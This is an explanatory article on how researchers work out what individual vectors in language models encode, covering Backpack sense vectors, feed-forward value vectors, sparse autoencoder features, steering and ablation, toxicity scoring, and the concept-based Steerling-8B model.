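# How to find out what individual sense and feature vectors encode in a language model

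## The vectors inside a language model and what it means for one to encode something

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Internally, it works with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training sets the numbers in many of these vectors, and nobody specifies beforehand what any of them should stand for. One branch of interpretability research tries to work out what a single learned vector encodes, such as a topic, a fact, a grammatical habit or a tone. If a vector does encode insults, an engineer can scale it down to reduce them, but if that label is wrong, scaling it down may do nothing or may damage something else.

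### From text to probabilities

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that many studies of single vectors use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a learned vector that represents it at the model's input. In the smallest GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers.

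GPT-2, like most language models, is a transformer. At each position in the text, a transformer starts with the token's embedding and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final vector *x* by an output matrix *E*, which has one row for each vocabulary item. The row for word *w*, multiplied entry by entry with *x* and summed, gives a single number, the logit of *w*. A function called softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities:

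$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot x)}{\sum_u \exp(e_u \cdot x)}$$

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 1 to a word's logit multiplies its odds relative to each other word by about 2.7, and adding 3 multiplies them by about 20.

If *x* is a sum of vectors, each logit is the sum of those vectors' contributions. A researcher can therefore multiply one of the vectors by *E* and list the words whose logits it raises and lowers, a method called vocabulary projection. In an ordinary transformer the result is approximate, because most models rescale the residual stream just before the output matrix and because the outputs of later layers depend on what earlier layers have added.

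Researchers mostly compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### Sense vectors, value vectors and features

Sense vectors are part of the Backpack, an architecture that Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues designed to have interpretable parts (*Backpack Language Models*, 2023). A Backpack learns several fixed sense vectors for each vocabulary item, sixteen in most of their experiments, and predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far. A transformer computes the weights from the whole text. Because the weights are never negative, a sense vector raises and lowers the scores of the same words wherever it appears, and only the strength of the effect changes.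 For example, one sense of "science" raises "fiction", "literacy" and "denial", another raises "settled", and a third raises "experiments" and "rats". These senses are closer to patterns in which words appear with "science" than to dictionary definitions.

Value vectors sit in the feed-forward layers of ordinary transformers. Each such layer of the smallest GPT-2 holds 3,072 neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the output of a layer as

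$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of neuron *i* and *v<sub>i</sub>* its value vector. What the neuron adds to the logit of *w* is then *m<sub>i</sub>* times (*e<sub>w</sub>* · *v<sub>i</sub>*). The part in brackets never changes, so it ranks the whole vocabulary once and for all, while the activation depends on the text. One value vector in GPT-2 raises "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". The model has about 36,000 of them. Together they account for everything its feed-forward layers add, though not for what attention adds.

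A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that researchers train after the language model is finished. They record a great many activation vectors from one place in the model, often the residual stream after a given layer, and train the SAE to rewrite each one as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. In the version that Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, set out, the encoder and decoder are

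$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *f* is the activation of one feature, each column of *W<sub>d</sub>* is the vector that feature contributes, and the *b* terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

so the SAE pays for reconstructing badly and also pays for every bit of activity. The second charge keeps most features at zero on any given text. A feature thus has two halves, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the detecting half and the decoder as the generating half. On that paper's view an SAE is a large set of linear probes without labels, a probe being a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict some property. Nothing in the equations forces the two halves of a feature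 to share a meaning. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so an account of a prediction in terms of features leaves a remainder that no feature explains.

### Why researchers do not stop at neurons

Neurons are already part of the model, so we don't have to search for them. Their weakness is polysemanticity, which means that one neuron may be active for several unrelated reasons, for example on both Korean text and baseball scores. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) point out in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*.

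The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, since two directions picked at random typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. A model can use these extra directions with only a little interference between them, as long as few are in use at once. A single neuron then responds to a mixture of the directions that overlap with it.

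SAEs start from this hypothesis. They have many more features than the activation vector has dimensions, and their training penalizes activity because only a few features are assumed to apply to any text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with about 65,000 features on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose vectors have a couple of thousand dimensions. However, Han and colleagues observe that many SAE features still respond to several distinct patterns, so a feature needs the same scrutiny as a neuron.

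### Three claims in one label

Someone who writes that a vector "encodes toxicity" may be claiming any of the following:

- **Detection:** the vector is active on toxic text.
- **Promotion:** adding the vector makes toxic words more likely.
- **Necessity:** the model needs the vector to produce toxic text, and stops producing it when the vector is gone.

A toy model shows how much these can differ. Suppose it continues "You dear" or "You useless" with either "friend" or "idiot", and the logits start at 1 for "friend" and 0 for "idiot". The model has three units. A *rudeness unit* is active on "You useless" and adds nothing to either logit. An *insult unit* adds 3 to the logit of "idiot" when active, but it is active only on lists of synonyms, so it is inactive on both texts. An *address unit* is active on both texts because both address somebody as "you". It adds nothing to either logit directly,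 but a later neuron adds 3 to the logit of "idiot" whenever the address unit is active and the text contains "useless". Without intervention, the model therefore gives "idiot" a probability of 27% after "You dear" and 88% after "You useless".

| Unit | Active on | "idiot" after "You dear", unit turned up | "idiot" after "You useless", unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness unit | "You useless" only | 27% | 88% |
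| Insult unit | neither text | 88% | 88% |
| Address unit | both texts | 27% | 27% |

Only the rudeness unit meets the criterion for detection, only the insult unit meets the one for promotion, and only the address unit meets the one for necessity. A researcher who read only the texts would call the rudeness unit the model's toxicity vector, even though switching it off would change nothing.

In real features too, what activates a feature often differs from what it does to the model's output. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the tokens on which a feature is most active that are also among the twenty words its vector most promotes. The output score measures how far those words rise in the model's prediction when the feature is turned up. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature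 from layer 8 was active on the word "primary", which was also among the words its vector most promoted. Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Turning it up moderately did nothing, and turning it up hard made the model repeat "school". A feature from layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up by the right amount made the model write fluent sentences about a girl's hair. This feature may still have responded to text about hair, because the input score counts only the exact tokens where activity peaks, and a feature that promotes "hair" as the next word may well peak on the word before it.

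Researchers usually test the other two claims, which go beyond detection, by intervening while the model runs. Steering adds, scales or fixes a vector to test promotion, and ablation removes a vector's contribution to test necessity. To measure the effect of removing an SAE feature, Hoang and colleagues compare the model's logits when it runs on the full reconstruction with its logits when it runs on the reconstruction minus that feature. Using the original activation as the baseline would have counted the SAE's reconstruction error as an effect of the feature. They repeat the removal across many texts and find that few features shift the logits in one consistent direction, so a claim about promotion may hold in one context but not in another.

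Necessity is the easiest of the three to misjudge. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports three features that can stand in for one another. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers on unrelated control tasks intact, while suppressing all three reduced those answers to placeholder text. An ablation that changes nothing may therefore show only that another feature can take over. Necessity can also be overstated. If removing a set of features breaks unrelated tasks, as it did here, the set is necessary for toxic text only in the way that the address unit is.

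*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the effect of an ablation on its intended target by the average effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means the ablation did only general damage. The ratio therefore tests whether the effect is specific to the target, which a finding of necessity alone does not establish.

### Scoring the text that comes out

Promotion and necessity are claims about what a model writes, so testing them at scale requires automatic scores. Some scores measure whether the model still writes properly after an edit. The oldest of these is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and lower is better. Researchers may measure how well the edited model predicts human text, or have another model score the text that the edited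 model generates. Geva and colleagues used the first method when they turned up ten value vectors in GPT-2 to suppress toxic language, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. A known flaw of the second method is that text stuck in a loop can score well, because repetition is easy to predict.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed a score that compares a whole body of generated text with a body of human text. Let *P* be the distribution of human text and *Q* that of the model. The model can err by producing text that people would hardly write, or by failing to produce text that they do write. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, an average log-ratio between two distributions, measures each error, but it becomes infinite as soon as one distribution rules out something the other allows. MAUVE therefore measures both *P* and *Q* against a mixture,

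$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$$

MAUVE is the area under the curve that the two divergences, each scaled and passed through a negative exponential, trace as λ runs from 0 to 1. The score lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only if the distributions are identical. Nobody can enumerate all possible texts, so the software embeds a few thousand samples of each kind with a language model, sorts them into clusters and compares how the two kinds are distributed across the clusters. Steering hard towards one topic should lower MAUVE even if every sentence is fluent, because human text covers many topics.

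Measuring toxicity requires a separate score, and for most of a decade researchers got it from Perspective, a free classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a comment is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026 and is offering no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

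The standard test set, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), also relies on Perspective. It contains 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, each cut in half. A model continues each first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. The paper reports the highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above. GPT-2 produced such a continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. Many later studies use only a hard subset of 1,225 prompts, for which every unmodified model in the original test produced something extremely toxic.

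When Gehman and colleagues judged samples by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of web documents but only 80% of texts by GPT-2. Steering experiments score machine text, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated it. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised it on a collection that is half toxic. Both descriptions can be right, since a score of 0.7 may be an accurate probability for that collection but far too high for ordinary text, where toxicity is rare.

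Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the new versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore hard to compare, and the useful figure in an experiment is the change from a baseline scored at the same time.

The classifier's biases do not cancel out as easily. Perspective overrates the toxicity of text in African American English and of harmless sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I am a gay man", and it misses hatred expressed by implication. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Gehman and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the classifier's reliance on swearwords and slurs. An edit that removes only swearing can therefore produce most of the measured drop in toxicity, and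 researchers may then give the vector they edited a label much broader than its effect.

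## Language models built so that their vectors can be read

Most work on single vectors looks for meaning in a transformer that has already been trained. A smaller line of work changes the architecture before training, so that the model has to build its predictions from vectors that a person can inspect. One such model is the Backpack, which Hewitt and colleagues motivate with an example of gender bias. If a model continues "The CEO believes that" with "he" rather than "she", the bias comes from the word "CEO", because replacing it with "nurse" reverses the bias. Ideally, an engineer could remove this bias from every sentence with a single change to what "CEO" contributes. A transformer has no obvious place to make that change, because its layers mix each word with its context in a non-linear way.

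### How a Backpack makes a prediction

A Backpack computes its sense vectors with a feed-forward network. The network takes the embedding *e<sub>x</sub>* of a vocabulary item *x* and turns it into *k* vectors of the same length:

$$\big(C(x)_1, \ldots, C(x)_k\big) = \mathrm{FF}(e_x)$$

Storing sixteen vectors of 768 numbers for each of 50,257 vocabulary items would take about 618 million parameters. The shared network computes these vectors with about 46 million. Its only input is the vocabulary item, so a lookup table can replace the network after training.

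A separate part of the model computes the contextualisation weights. An ordinary transformer processes the text and gives a vector *h<sub>j</sub>* for every position *j*. For each sense index ℓ, two learned matrices then compare position *i*, where the model is about to predict the next token, with every position up to it:

$$\alpha_{\ell i j} = \frac{\exp(Q_\ell h_i \cdot K_\ell h_j)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(Q_\ell h_i \cdot K_\ell h_{j'})}$$

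This is essentially the formula that a transformer's attention layers use to weight earlier positions, with one set of weights for each sense. The weights for each sense index add up to 1 over the text, so more weight on sense 3 of "science" leaves less for sense 3 of the other words, without taking any from sense 10 of "science".

The model then adds up all the senses of all the words so far,

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

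and multiplies the result by the output matrix *E*, which also supplies the input embeddings, to get the logits. After 500 tokens, a prediction is a weighted sum of 8,000 sense vectors.

Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, write out what this means for the logit of a single word *w*. Because multiplying by *E* is a linear operation, the logit splits into one term per sense:

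$$e_w \cdot o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, \big(e_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

The part in brackets depends only on the word at position *j*, and the weight in front of it is never negative. Suppose one sense of "science" has a score of 8 for "settled" and −2 for "rats". With a weight of 0.5, it adds 4 to the logit for "settled" and subtracts 1 from the logit for "rats". With a weight of 0.05, it adds 0.4 and subtracts 0.1. The context can reduce these effects almost to zero, but it cannot make this sense lower the logit for "settled" or raise the logit for "rats".

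Vocabulary projection is approximate in most transformers, but in a Backpack it is exact up to the size of the weight on each sense vector, because the weighted sum of sense vectors goes to the output matrix without further layers or rescaling. Editing a sense vector also leaves all the weights for a given text unchanged, because the transformer that computes them takes only the embeddings as input.

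This guarantee covers only the vectors. A transformer computes their weights, and it is as hard to interpret as any other. A Backpack shows what the "settled" sense of "science" adds to a prediction, but not why that sense received a large weight in that context.

Hewitt and colleagues report that they often hear the concern that a sum of fixed vectors should be unable to handle something like negation. They answer that the contextualisation network can recognise the negation and move weight to other senses, provided that the words so far supply suitable ones. They say they do not know whether Backpacks are in general as expressive as transformers. They point out, however, that if there are at least as many linearly independent senses as dimensions, a sufficiently complex network could use the senses as an arbitrary basis and combine them into whatever output it needs. This would make the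 model expressive but less interpretable. A sense used only in this way would still make an exact contribution to each logit, but its highest-scoring words might not reveal its function.

### Training results from 2023

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks in three sizes on OpenWebText, a public approximation of the web text used to train GPT-2. They trained each model on 52 billion tokens, about five passes through the data. For comparison, they also trained a standalone transformer for each Backpack, the same size as the one that computes the Backpack's weights. The results for the largest pair follow.

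| Measure | Backpack, 170M parameters | Transformer, 124M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on OpenWebText | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikitext | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Accuracy on LAMBADA | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| Accuracy on BLiMP | 76.3% | 81.9% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context. BLiMP pairs sentences that differ in one point of grammar and tests whether a model gives the grammatical one the higher probability. The Backpack was better on LAMBADA and clearly worse on BLiMP. Hewitt and colleagues call this pattern curious but do not explain it.

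The Backpack reaches equal perplexity with over a third more parameters, takes about 1.4 times as long to run, and needed longer to converge in training. It also compared less favorably at the largest of the three sizes than at the smallest. Its lead in perplexity on OpenWebText shrank from 2.9 points to 0.1, while its deficit on BLiMP grew from 2.2 percentage points to 5.6. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate from, and Hewitt and colleagues leave open whether the architecture would remain a viable alternative in larger models.

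They also varied the number of senses in the middle-sized model, training it for half as many steps. Perplexity was 38.6 with one sense per word, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with sixteen and 24.1 with sixty-four. Going from one sense to four added only 1.3 million parameters to a model of 74 million, so the increase in size cannot explain why perplexity fell by nearly a quarter. The extra vectors may not explain all of the improvement either, because a Backpack with four senses also has four sets of weights over the text instead of one.

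### Why the senses specialise

The model is trained only to predict the next token, yet a sense index tends to play a similar role in many words. For example, sense 12 mostly raises the scores of related words, sense 3 raises the scores of likely continuations of the word, and sense 14 raises the scores of typical objects when the word is a verb.

Hewitt and colleagues guess that senses should at least become linearly independent, because if one sense were a combination of the others, the model would effectively have fewer senses and its perplexity would be higher. This explains why the senses differ, but not why people can name the differences. They suggest two possible reasons for that. The shared feed-forward network computes sense 12 of every word with largely the same parameters, and the contextualisation network may learn to weight senses with similar roles in similar ways. Training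 a Backpack with separately stored senses would help to tell these two explanations apart.

To check the roles on more than a handful of words, they used lexical similarity tests, a standard way of evaluating word vectors. In these tests, people have rated how similar or related the two words in each pair are. The researcher computes the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors and measures how well the ranking of pairs by cosine similarity agrees with the ranking by human ratings, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. In a Backpack, the researcher can use a single sense index, for example comparing sense 12 of one word with sense 12 of the other, or take the lowest similarity over all the sense indices, so that two words count as similar only if they are similar in every sense.

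| Vectors compared | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, lowest over all senses | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| Transformer, 124M parameters | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
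| Best specialised method | 0.605 | 0.528 | 0.835 | 0.807 |

Sense 12 beats GPT-J, an open transformer about 35 times as large, on three of the four tests. Sense 14 is the best of the Backpack's vectors on SimVerb-3500, which contains only verbs, and is unremarkable on the other tests. This result fits the role that Hewitt and colleagues had assigned to Sense 14 based on its word lists.

The comparison with GPT-J is less impressive than it sounds, because the GPT-J figures come from its embedding matrix. That matrix holds GPT-J's only context-free word vectors, and a model of that size does most of its computation in the layers above. The result does show that a sense index keeps its role across thousands of word pairs, which is much better evidence than a few well-chosen lists. It does not measure how much weight sense 12 receives when the model processes real text.

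Hewitt and colleagues write that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, "but we believe no architecture is." In their view, an architecture provides tools, and the value of those tools depends on how well the learned senses happen to specialise for a given purpose. They add that a list of top-scoring words shows only a small part of a sense, because every sense has a score for every item in the vocabulary.

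### Backpacks for Chinese characters and for sentences

English suits a Backpack because many of its tokens are whole words. Hewitt and colleagues concede that word fragments are hard to interpret even in English, and in other languages tokens may match units of meaning much less well. Sun and Hewitt tested this with Chinese, using single characters as tokens. Most Chinese words have several characters, and the meaning of a word often doesn't follow from the meanings of its characters. The word for "computer" combines "electric" and "brain", some loanwords use characters only for their sound, and a four-character idiom may stand for an entire story.

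Sun and Hewitt's larger Backpack had 134 million parameters and sixteen senses per character, and they compared it with a transformer of 104 million parameters. Perplexity was 9.18 for the Backpack and 8.87 for the transformer. On a test of predicting a missing word from a long passage, the Backpack got 4.16% right at the first attempt and the transformer 4.27%. Sun and Hewitt describe the Backpack's accuracy on this test as significantly improved, but it was higher only in a much smaller pair of models, where the Backpack scored 2.98% and the transformer 2.44%. They also found the Backpack harder to train. Its weighted sum has no normalisation, which makes vocabulary projection exact but also allowed a bad batch of data to change the sense vectors drastically and make the gradients explode.

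The senses again took on recognisable roles. Sense 10 mostly completes two-character words, and sense 12 makes characters with related meanings more likely. Sense 12 also covers relatedness in the English model, presumably by coincidence, since nothing in training ties a role to a sense number.

Sun and Hewitt hypothesized that when a word's meaning is not in its characters, a Backpack gives the characters' senses similar relative weights wherever the word appears, so that their sum acts as a fixed vector for the whole word. In over 90% of cases, the proportions changed by no more than 20% from one context to another. A plain average of the characters' sense vectors also agreed better with human similarity ratings than the transformer's input embeddings did. A sense of one character may therefore be too small a unit to label, because in such a word the stable meaning belongs to a combination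 of senses across two or more characters.

Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, applied the design to an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector for other programs to search, compare or classify. Its weights can draw on words to the left and the right. It has eight senses per token and 171 million parameters. Anand and colleagues first trained it to fill in masked words in web text. They then used triplets of sentences, two in the same style and one in a different style, to train it to move the vectors of the matching pair closer together.

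They tried several ways of combining the senses into one vector for a sentence, including averaging all of them, keeping only the sense with the largest total contribution to the sentence, and blending the senses in proportion to their contributions. On STEL, a test of how well vectors represent style, a comparable model without senses scored 31.6% with synthetic triplets and texts of up to 128 tokens. Under the same conditions, the average scored 37.5%, the best blend 38.3%, and the single sense 28.5%.

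The last figure matters to anyone looking for one sense per attribute. Anand and colleagues report that particular senses capture particular styles, such as emoji use and sarcasm, and they say the design can separate aspects of meaning equally well. But a sentence has many stylistic properties at once, and a vector built from one sense loses too many of them. Anand and colleagues also suspect that forcing each sentence into one sense prevents several senses from specialising on the same data.

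iBERT did badly when the only training signal was whether two texts had the same author. On a second test, called style-or-content, the version that averages the senses fell from 92.3% to 8.0%, while the model without senses fell from 91.5% to 27.5%. Anand and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model was using topic as a stand-in for style and that iBERT's more separated senses could not. This explanation doesn't quite work. They describe the test as a choice between two options, so guessing would give about 50%, and a model at 8% is choosing the wrong option with great regularity. A model that matched sentences by topic would do just that, which suggests that iBERT was relying on content more than the ordinary model was.

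### Steerling-8B and concepts named in advance

People name the senses of a Backpack after training, by looking at which words each sense makes more likely. For Steerling-8B, the company Guide Labs first drew up a list of concepts, labelled its training text with them, and then trained an eight-billion-parameter model that has a vector for each. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model for its developer in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, and all the figures below are the developer's own. They argue against explaining a finished model on the grounds that nothing in its training makes the explanation valid. On this view, a probe or an SAE feature may pick up something that the model never uses.

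Madsen and colleagues automated the labelling of more than a trillion tokens. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had Mistral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, tag each passage, which produced 14 million distinct tags. They sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral-Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then added about 120 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and a few other categories, which brought the library to 33,732 concepts. Finally, they trained a small classifier on 2.3 million of the tagged passages and used it to label all 11 billion passages of training text.

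The labels are noisy. When a language model rated the relevance of the classifier's labels from 1 to 5, the average was 2.94 on passages outside the classifier's training data. The labels are also coarse, because each one applies to a whole passage and doesn't mark the tokens that express the concept.

The model itself generates text by diffusion. It starts from a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in step by step, beginning wherever it is most confident, instead of writing strictly from left to right. A concept module sits between the last layer and the output matrix and splits the hidden state *h*, the vector that would normally go straight to that matrix, into three parts:

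$$h = \sum_i a_i K_i + \sum_j b_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each *K<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of a known concept from the library. Each *U<sub>j</sub>* belongs to an unknown concept, which the model learns without a label, and there are three times as many of these. The activations *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* lie between 0 and 1, and the residual ε is whatever remains. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts take part at any one position. The logit of *w* then splits in the same way as in a Backpack:

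$$e_w \cdot h = \sum_i a_i (e_w \cdot K_i) + \sum_j b_j (e_w \cdot U_j) + e_w \cdot \varepsilon$$

A concept therefore also pushes the same words in the same direction in every context. Unlike a Backpack's sense vectors, a concept doesn't belong to a particular word. The model also has a remainder, which a Backpack doesn't have.

This decomposition is exact, as Madsen and colleagues stress, but only because ε is defined as the difference between the two sides. The equation would hold even if the concept vectors were random, so training has to make them meaningful. One part of the training objective rewards the model when a known concept is active somewhere in a passage that carries its label. Another trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave over, and a third penalises overlap between the two groups. Training also drops the residual at random, which discourages the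 model from relying on it for predictions.

### How much of the prediction has a name

To measure the result, Madsen and colleagues take the absolute size of each group's contribution to a logit and compute

$$\frac{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

The base model averaged 0.876 over predictions at the end of its second phase of training, so the residual made up about 12%. The other 88% includes both known and unknown concepts, and the unknown ones have no labels, so it isn't the share of the prediction that people can read. The formula also uses absolute values, so contributions that cancel out still count. If the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the formula gives 0.91, although the net effect comes entirely from the residual. Madsen and colleagues could have forced the value to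 1 by removing the residual, but found that this reduced the model's capability too much.

A vector's label can also be inaccurate even when its contribution to each logit is calculated correctly. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a vector labelled "sports" that also encodes something about gender, a problem they call concept leakage. A reader who trusted the label would misunderstand what the vector does. Early in training, the researchers replaced the model's own activations with the ones from the labels, partly to prevent leakage, and later stopped doing so.

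Their human study partly tests the names. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw the words that are unusually frequent in passages carrying its label and judged whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They rated 55% of cases recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, annotators rated possible names for the same word lists from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The library's own names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

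The names evidently describe the labelled text well. But the word lists came from the training corpus, not from Steerling-8B, so the study did not test the model's own vectors. Those vectors were only checked automatically. A language model compared the name and description of each concept in a random sample with the words that the concept's vector raises most, and gave an average score of 3.77 out of 5. That score is respectable, but many individual vectors could still fail to match their names.

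Madsen and colleagues nonetheless call the model inherently interpretable, which seems to contradict Hewitt and colleagues' view that no architecture is. Much of the disagreement is about what the term means. Madsen and colleagues use it for specific questions, such as how much each concept contributed to an output, and explicitly do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

### Steering Steerling-8B

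A model that uses a vector for each concept should be easy to steer. Adding a concept's vector to the hidden state, from a chosen layer upwards, should turn the text towards that concept. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low.

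| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| First phase, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| First phase, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Second phase, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the first phase, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did but damaged the text. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, did not become active in the concept module at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the model never having been trained with an added concept vector.

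In the second phase they therefore included short periods of practice on text with labels for individual tokens. They added a concept's vector at the tokens that express it, and rewarded the model for activating the concept and for making words typical of it more likely. A smaller experiment compared training with and without this practice. The practice raised the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244 and the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139, so it mainly improved the steered text, and most of the stronger response to steering came from the rest of the second phase. The final combined score of 1.148 is still slightly below what a simple prompt had achieved on the earlier, weaker model.

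Knowing what a vector contributes at the output is not enough to predict what it does elsewhere in the model. The model was built to use each concept vector in computing its output, and the vector's effect on the logits was known exactly. But adding the vector a few layers earlier did not reliably produce the concept, because the later layers had to process it first.

A concept's vector makes some words more likely and others less likely, so subtracting it to suppress the concept also raises the probability of words it had made less likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They solved this by also adjusting the logits directly, lowering only those of the words that the concept promotes.

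### The cost in capability

The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues compare it with six open models of similar size, trained with two to sixteen times as much compute. Among these, LLaMA 2 7B averaged 48.2%, DeepSeek 7B 49.3%, LLaMA 3 8B 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B 67.3%. The mean of the six is 57.8%, about six points above Steerling-8B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Steerling-8B scored 19 points below LLaMA 3. The gap between the two models' averages widened after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and LLaMA 3 55.4% on a slightly different set of tests.

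The models also differ in training data and compute, so these gaps do not measure how much interpretability lowers performance. Madsen and colleagues also took most of the other models' scores from those models' own reports, which may have used different test conditions. For a fairer comparison, they trained pairs of smaller models that differ only in whether they have the concept module. They conclude from these pairs that the module lowers performance by the same small amount at every scale. The module's share of the parameters does fall, from about 89% in a model of 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B.

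The conclusion about performance is less secure. It rests on curves fitted to small models, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the concept library takes up so much of the smallest ones that it distorts the fit. They estimate that, with unlimited parameters and data, the diffusion models with concepts would still have a loss of 1.94 (90% interval about 0.14 to 2.47), compared with 2.66 for the same models without concepts. If these estimates were right, the concept module would improve a very large model, which nobody claims. The fits therefore leave largely undetermined how much the module hurts performance at the scale of Steerling-8B.

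## Reading a vector from the words it promotes

Vocabulary projection is usually the easiest way to get a first idea of what a vector encodes, because it requires no text. A researcher multiplies the vector by the output matrix *E* and sorts the vocabulary by score, from the items the vector promotes most to those it suppresses most.

To see what the scores mean, suppose a model has only four words in its vocabulary and its vectors have two numbers each. The vector we want to read is *v* = (2, 1), and all four words are equally likely before the model adds it.

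| Word | Row of *E* | Score | Probability before | With *v* at weight 0.5 | With *v* at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (1, 0) | 2 | 25% | 45.5% | 64.4% |
| tea | (0, 1) | 1 | 25% | 27.6% | 23.7% |
| rain | (1, −2) | 0 | 25% | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| law | (−1, 1) | −1 | 25% | 10.2% | 3.2% |

Each score is the dot product of *v* with the word's row. If the model adds *v* with weight *a*, a word with score *s* gains *a* · *s* in its logit, and

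$$\exp(\text{logit} + a s) = \exp(\text{logit}) \cdot e^{a s}$$

The vector therefore multiplies the word's unnormalised probability by *e<sup>as</sup>*. At weight 1, the four factors are 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 0.37. Softmax then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

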